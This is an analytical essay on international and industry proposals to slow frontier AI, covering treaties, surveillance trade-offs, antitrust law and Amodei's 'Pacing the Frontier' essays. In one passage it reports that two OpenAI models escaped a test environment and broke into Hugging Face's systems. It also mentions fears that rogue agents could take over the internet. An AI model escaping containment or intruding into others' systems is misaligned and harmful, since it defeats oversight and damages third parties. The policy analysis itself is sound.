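The companies might not stay independent either. A reader of the announcement asked why a government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it to private companies, when taking them over would be simpler and more popular. If both governments did this, the deal would join two national projects instead of many competing developers.

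At the end of the story, around 2040, governments are confident that the AIs are safe and give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Different countries could give their AIs different values, and the AIs would bargain with one another, so this is not quite Alexander's Gardener. But people who had given up control of their weapons might be unable to correct a mistake.

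### The price of open research

Open publication also helps anyone who wants to cheat. In an online discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers who could publish freely would probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, so limits on large data centres would achieve little. The reader wanted governments to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and to punish anyone who passed it on.

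Someone on the project's side accepted that this might have benefits, but warned that it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy would also give the two governments a monopoly on the most important knowledge about AI, which would remove the plan's best protection against concentrated power. One commenter preferred to let research continue and restrict the supply of chips much more severely, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

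### Bargaining in place of a vote

In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they could learn little from testing an AI before release if it kept changing afterwards. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, governments ban a training method everywhere if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

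The critic objects that strong countries can already get their way by threats without an agreement. A treaty is supposed to limit what they can gain that way, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes was meant to do. Governments would also hesitate to sign if a dispute could go straight from argument to the destruction of their data centres. The critic suspects that the lack of intermediate steps is deliberate, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

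Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better institution if somebody designed one. He thought open research and the mutual threat would be a large improvement even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. He compared the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

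That alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without a voting rule, but its members had a common enemy, and the alliance broke down soon after they defeated it. In the critic's example, the World Trade Organization, the appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A written procedure would give the two governments more options to try before either used its power to destroy, but it would not restrain a government that had decided to ignore it.

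### Whether China would want a deal

The plan assumes that China will fear falling behind. In the story, the United States has better AI and far more computing power in 2029, and its lead is growing, so an enforced tie looks attractive to Beijing.

The critic is less sure that China would agree. An American lead of perhaps eight months might shrink, or might not bring dominance, and Chinese leaders might not believe in the danger even if it were real. China already leads in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. As a rising power, it may see little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

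Kokotajlo conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American models, which supports the critic. But the United States had received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and that gap would matter most in an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Beijing has less to give up by agreeing to a limit, but it may also feel less need for one. The best time for a deal may be while both governments doubt they would win the race.

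The people who wrote Plan A do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Alexander answers that governments in a crisis use whatever plan is ready, so somebody should prepare a good one. That is a fair reason to write the plan, but it does not make the plan more likely to work once the two governments take it up.

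### Monitoring nearly all AI use

Inspectors need access to the traffic passing through data centres to check whether they are doing forbidden work. The critic says the plan would let governments read this traffic in plain text. By the 2030s people might use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read everything they sent to AI could watch almost everything they did.

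The plan lets some AI companies promise to keep no record of a conversation. It caps worldwide computing at each level of privacy, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Computing equal to 100,000 H100s could run with a full guarantee of privacy, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic one, and 100 billion with none. If people used all three allowances, full privacy would cover about a millionth of the computing. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, so people could not escape monitoring by running one on their own machines.

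Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse on most other paths, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use. This concession is important because it means the deal does not depend on its harshest terms. Dropping the ban would be risky, however, if a model that anyone can download could help somebody start a pandemic.

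### The near twin

The critic also noted that the privacy guarantee is easy to remove. The threat of mutual destruction discourages each government from hiding chips, but nothing comparable discourages it from reading its citizens' conversations.

A commenter argued more generally that any plan that deals with the danger from AI and keeps power divided has a nearly identical version in which those who carry it out keep the power for themselves. In the commenter's view, they would always do better by choosing that version. One example is Plan A without the privacy guarantee, and the commenter asked why China would choose to include the guarantee. The commenter thought that only Plan S, in which governments stop advanced AI development for decades, could avoid the problem.

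Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of several governments, some of them still democracies because open research had made a coup harder, would be far less bad than one dictator. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it leaves open what would keep the governments to this better outcome. The critic also doubted that the smaller democracies would have much say, since China would object to any arrangement that let them outvote it.

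The argument is most damaging to the parts of Plan A that protect outsiders. The American and Chinese governments each want to inspect the other's data centres, so each has a reason to enforce the inspection terms. Neither has the same reason to insist that the other's citizens can have private conversations with AI, or that companies in Brazil catch up. The two governments could drop these promises together without either having a grievance.

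The commenter goes too far in saying that the two governments would always prefer the near twin. Presidents leave office, courts and legislatures can object, and a company could win customers by protecting their privacy. Other countries could have leverage too, especially the Netherlands and Taiwan, because chipmaking depends on them. The plan would be harder to corrupt if such countries had real votes or could shut down data centres themselves. As Alexander describes it, they would have neither, so Kokotajlo's replies only partly answer the objection.

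### A treaty to halt development

A long halt would leave much less power for anyone to keep, because nobody would have superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

The proposed treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

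The treaty would also restrict research. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which anyone would check. Officials would therefore ban some work on AI methods and chips, monitor other work, and interview researchers. Plan A relies on open research to spread power, while this treaty would make it illegal to publish some research.

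An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Its decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that manages the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could act alone to change some limits, but only for thirty days. The two countries could also amend the treaty for every member without asking the rest.

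Surprise inspections would need the Council's unanimous approval too, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty therefore relies mainly on force to stop a powerful country that cheats. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could probably block a finding against itself.

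A country could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence, so in effect it would remain bound by the Council's limits.

Judged by whether countries consent to it and can leave, this would be a central authority over most of the world, but not over the two countries that run it. Scher and colleagues would give those two great powers a veto over nearly everything, whereas Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment.

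They accept that monitored data centres and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. It is less reassuring about how the treaty would end, since there is no expiry date and the two countries with the most power under the treaty would decide when the danger had passed. In a version for conference proceedings, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeat that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

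### A convention at the last moment

Governments could also agree now on when to negotiate, and leave the rules until later. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests this in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note that Forethought published in January 2026. A panel of experts would use AI tests and economic data to help decide when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once the panel made that decision.

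Other countries that verifiably paused and did not steal models could send delegates to a convention. It would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and how to protect democracy once armies no longer needed human soldiers. If a month-long pause proved too short, the delegates could extend it.

MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or even to use nuclear weapons. Those threats might no longer work after an intelligence explosion. But the delegates would only advise, and he expects the United States to be "calling the shots", much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter. He thinks giving other countries more power would make the plan much less feasible.

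He also considers the objection that the United States would soon be strong enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties might require countries to develop AI together from then on. The first answer depends on American goodwill. The second could work if the partners gained real control before the pause ended, but that would be hard to arrange in a month.

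MacAskill assumes that the leader is well over a month ahead, and admits that a month-long pause may also be too long if the lead is only a few months. With China about three months behind, the United States would lose a third of its lead if it paused for a month and China did not. A reader added that the panel might announce an intelligence explosion that was not happening, or wait for one that never came while slower dangers accumulated.

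| | Plan A | Draft treaty | Global convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Governments bargain, and the strongest count for most | The United States and China, each with a veto | Experts start the pause, and the United States leads the drafting |
| **Who enforces** | Each country regulates its own companies, under the threat of mutual destruction | The Council can call for sanctions, and members can attack a violator | MacAskill leaves this to the treaties |
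| **How members leave** | A collapse costs them the data centres built since the deal | A year's notice, and the loss of their AI chips | He proposes no terms |

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

All three proposals need the United States and China to cooperate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

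Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

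These are small steps compared with letting foreign auditors into data centres, but Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty beginning with similar ones, such as hotlines between officials, a joint declaration and other confidence-building measures. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

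## When rival companies agree to slow down

AI companies could slow down before any government regulates them or reaches a deal with China. But if American companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break the law, because competitors who agree to produce less are usually running a cartel.

### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

The payoffs in the two-developer game include only what the developers get. Suppose the developers were two bakeries, choosing between high prices instead of "careful" and low prices instead of "fast". Competition would push both toward low prices, and both would want an agreement to keep prices high, but their customers would be better off without one. Antitrust law bans such agreements so that companies keep competing.

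People who want AI developers to slow down believe that the race between them harms people outside the companies. Even if they are right, an agreement to slow down could also raise the companies' profits. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training new models. If they agree to train half as often, and no other company can take their customers, each saves $5 billion a year while subscribers keep paying for older models. The companies save the same amount whether or not they use the extra time to make AI safer.

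An agreement could also shut out newcomers. If its members persuade everyone to require safety tests that cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. Members who design the tests can also choose ones their own models already pass. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

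### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including fixing prices and limiting output, are normally illegal *per se*, so courts do not consider the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

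Courts sometimes make exceptions for unfamiliar arrangements, or for industries that cannot work without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules before they can sell tickets to a match. But even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks judges would be similarly unwilling to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous, although they might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders.

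The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that has four versions. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have adequate precautions.

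| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | The companies promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, which tells them all when to pause | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
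| Legal duty | The government requires the pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The promises, inspections and penalties that would make rivals trust a pause would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Other kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead thinks companies could probably test one another's models and share accident reports without breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Companies would face more legal risk if they exchanged planned release dates, or if one agreed to serve businesses while the other served consumers. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

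Companies have little official guidance on where the legal limits are. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry on the subject. New guidelines would not remove the risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if both agencies approve of an agreement. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual damages.

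Congress could change this in several ways. A 1993 law already tells courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, but it does not cover agreements to restrict output. In his 2025 paper, Felstead suggested extending the law to pauses that companies agree through an open, time-limited and reviewable process. A year later he thought the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels, though he did not expect one soon. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July 2026 would protect companies when they share information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), but it would not cover a slowdown.

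Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a special exemption, although many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One argued that antitrust officials have no expertise in weighing competition against safety, and that if they did it once, people would ask them to do the same for many other social goals.

### Two letters in July

By the summer of 2026 the American government was already restricting some advanced models, and several companies feared that it would restrict open-weight models next. In a letter dated 24 July, 235 companies and organizations defended open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts that Microsoft organized the letter and that the signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. They also defended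 distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Many of them had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more companies run models.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

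On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they were alarmed after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

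Someone could consistently support both letters, because the companies' letter was about who may have AI models and the employees' letter was about how fast the best ones should improve. But the employees did not say who would decide when to use the tools, and much of the later argument was about that.

### A proposal, a lawsuit and an accord

Amodei gave his own answer in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

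- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee and report on its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with legal support from governments.
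- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Amodei had written that some conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman soon said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

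On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They treated Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake, and they will not need to if the court decides that the agreement was illegal *per se*.

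Plaintiffs in an antitrust case must prove an agreement. In a 2007 case, the Supreme Court held that companies do not break antitrust law merely by behaving alike, so several chief executives can each lawfully say they favour slowing down. Weeks of private talks are stronger evidence of an agreement. But if the companies discussed only how to test their models, the talks were probably lawful.

Eleven days after the lawsuit, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president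 said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the promises limits how fast a company may develop AI, so they carry little antitrust risk and do little to slow the race.

### What a delay is worth

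Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), relied much more on law. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The government could also block the release or internal use of a model that was too dangerous. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

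He also wanted to keep two other checks on companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complies with the new law.

Anthropic took two smaller steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make AI more capable, and it delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), by Lifland of the AI Futures Project, estimates what such measures would achieve.

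| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

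The delay in pretraining has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect of one week would be far shorter than the delay.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In that model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. During any wait, researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they do not confirm each other. But they suggest that Amodei's measures fall well short of the extra year or two he wanted for safety research.

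Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to 85 when it ought to stop. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice, but he wants the United States to pause AI research and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the American lead is much too short for a domestic slowdown to buy that much time.

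Acting alone, though, Anthropic could hardly delay much longer without risking its lead.

### Who should set the pace

The proposals of 2026 gave the decision to very different people.

| Proposal | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| Letter on open-weight models | Many developers and users, each for themselves |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The employees left this open |
| Amodei's September essay | Each company at first, then companies with government support, then governments |
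| White House accord | The companies, with auditors and their own boards |
| Amodei's November essay | Lawmakers and a government agency |

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf objects to letting the industry decide. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

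Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has to admit its supervisors and faces heavy fines if it disobeys them. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth as much for similar work would be tempted to apply for one. He expects the evaluators' relationship with the companies to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

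He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called for government powers to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and in his November essay he proposed making evaluators compulsory. A law could also stop companies from paying evaluators directly, by collecting a fee from every developer and letting a public agency hire the evaluators. The agency would still struggle to keep staff, because AI companies could offer them several times the salary.

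In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request for legal protection "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was describing the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

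The suspicion is reasonable when the companies want protection for work they can already do, such as testing one another's models. It is weaker for a binding slowdown, which even Felstead, who opposes a general exemption for AI companies, finds legally risky to a serious degree. But an exemption would only permit an agreement, and the companies would still choose its terms. If Congress required a slowdown instead, the companies would not need an exemption, and elected representatives would choose the terms.

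### The exchange with Gavin Baker

Some critics think a law would serve the leading companies just as well. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that he had heard Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He thought Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and that an agency for approving models would create long queues and help China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly accuses Amodei of having a commercial interest in regulation.

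Amodei replied that people do not have to choose between letting regulators concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need enormous computing power. Open-weight models help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. In his view, fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

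He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies but not their challengers. He said SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wanted stricter tests for the most advanced models than for others, and a slowdown that would let companies catch up.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, supports him with the example of restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite strict food rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant is cheap. The cost of safety tests is a minor obstacle for a company that already spends billions on training, but it could be prohibitive for a small developer, which is why exemptions matter.

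Amodei is right that this is a false choice, since a rule can restrain a dominant company as well as protect it. Whether his own rules would restrain one depends on their details.

### Which rules would spread power

The effect of a speed limit on AI development depends on which companies it covers. Suppose the leading company's AI improves by 1 point a month, and a challenger is 3 points behind and improving at the same rate. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the challenger catches up in six months. If it halves both speeds, the challenger stays 3 points behind, and the leader's lead in time doubles because the challenger needs six months, instead of three, to reach the leader's present level.

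A challenger that catches up with the leader would have to obey the same limit, or it would become the new leader and race ahead. A foreign company that the law doesn't cover could do this. Catching up would also increase the risk of a disaster, because more companies would have AI powerful enough to cause one.

Other details matter in the same way.

| Question | More likely to spread power | More likely to entrench the leaders |
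|---|---|---|
| Who must take the tests? | Developers of the most capable models | Every developer |
| Who designs the tests? | A public body that also hears from small developers | A committee of the largest companies |
| What must open-weight developers do? | Test for specific dangers before release | Monitor or recall every copy |
| How long do the rules last? | Until a fixed date, unless lawmakers renew them | Indefinitely |

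Amodei's proposals do fairly well at specifying who must take the tests. But a revenue threshold could miss a small company with a very dangerous model, while a fixed capability threshold would gradually cover more developers as the technology became cheaper. A Lawfare commentary on his writing similarly warns that the definitions of AI in proposed laws may not suit future models. Lawmakers could instead cover any model close to the best one available and update the list of covered models every few months.

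Amodei's position is weaker on open-weight models and distillation. Challengers can use distillation to learn from the leaders at low cost, so the crackdown Anthropic demands would protect its lead over them. There may still be good reasons for a crackdown, especially if copying also spreads dangerous abilities. The best open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier that rules for leading models would soon apply to them. A developer whose model anyone can download cannot meet some duties that a closed company can, such as cutting off a customer who misuses its AI. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, and whether they do will depend on duties like these.

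Amodei also supports a body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version could hire experts quickly, but the largest companies might dominate it unless small developers and the public had seats on its board.

Rules that restrain companies may still give too much power to the government. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration held back several advanced models under few clear rules. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk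 is so immature. Companies could appeal to a court, but a suspension can do its damage in a few weeks, before most courts would rule.
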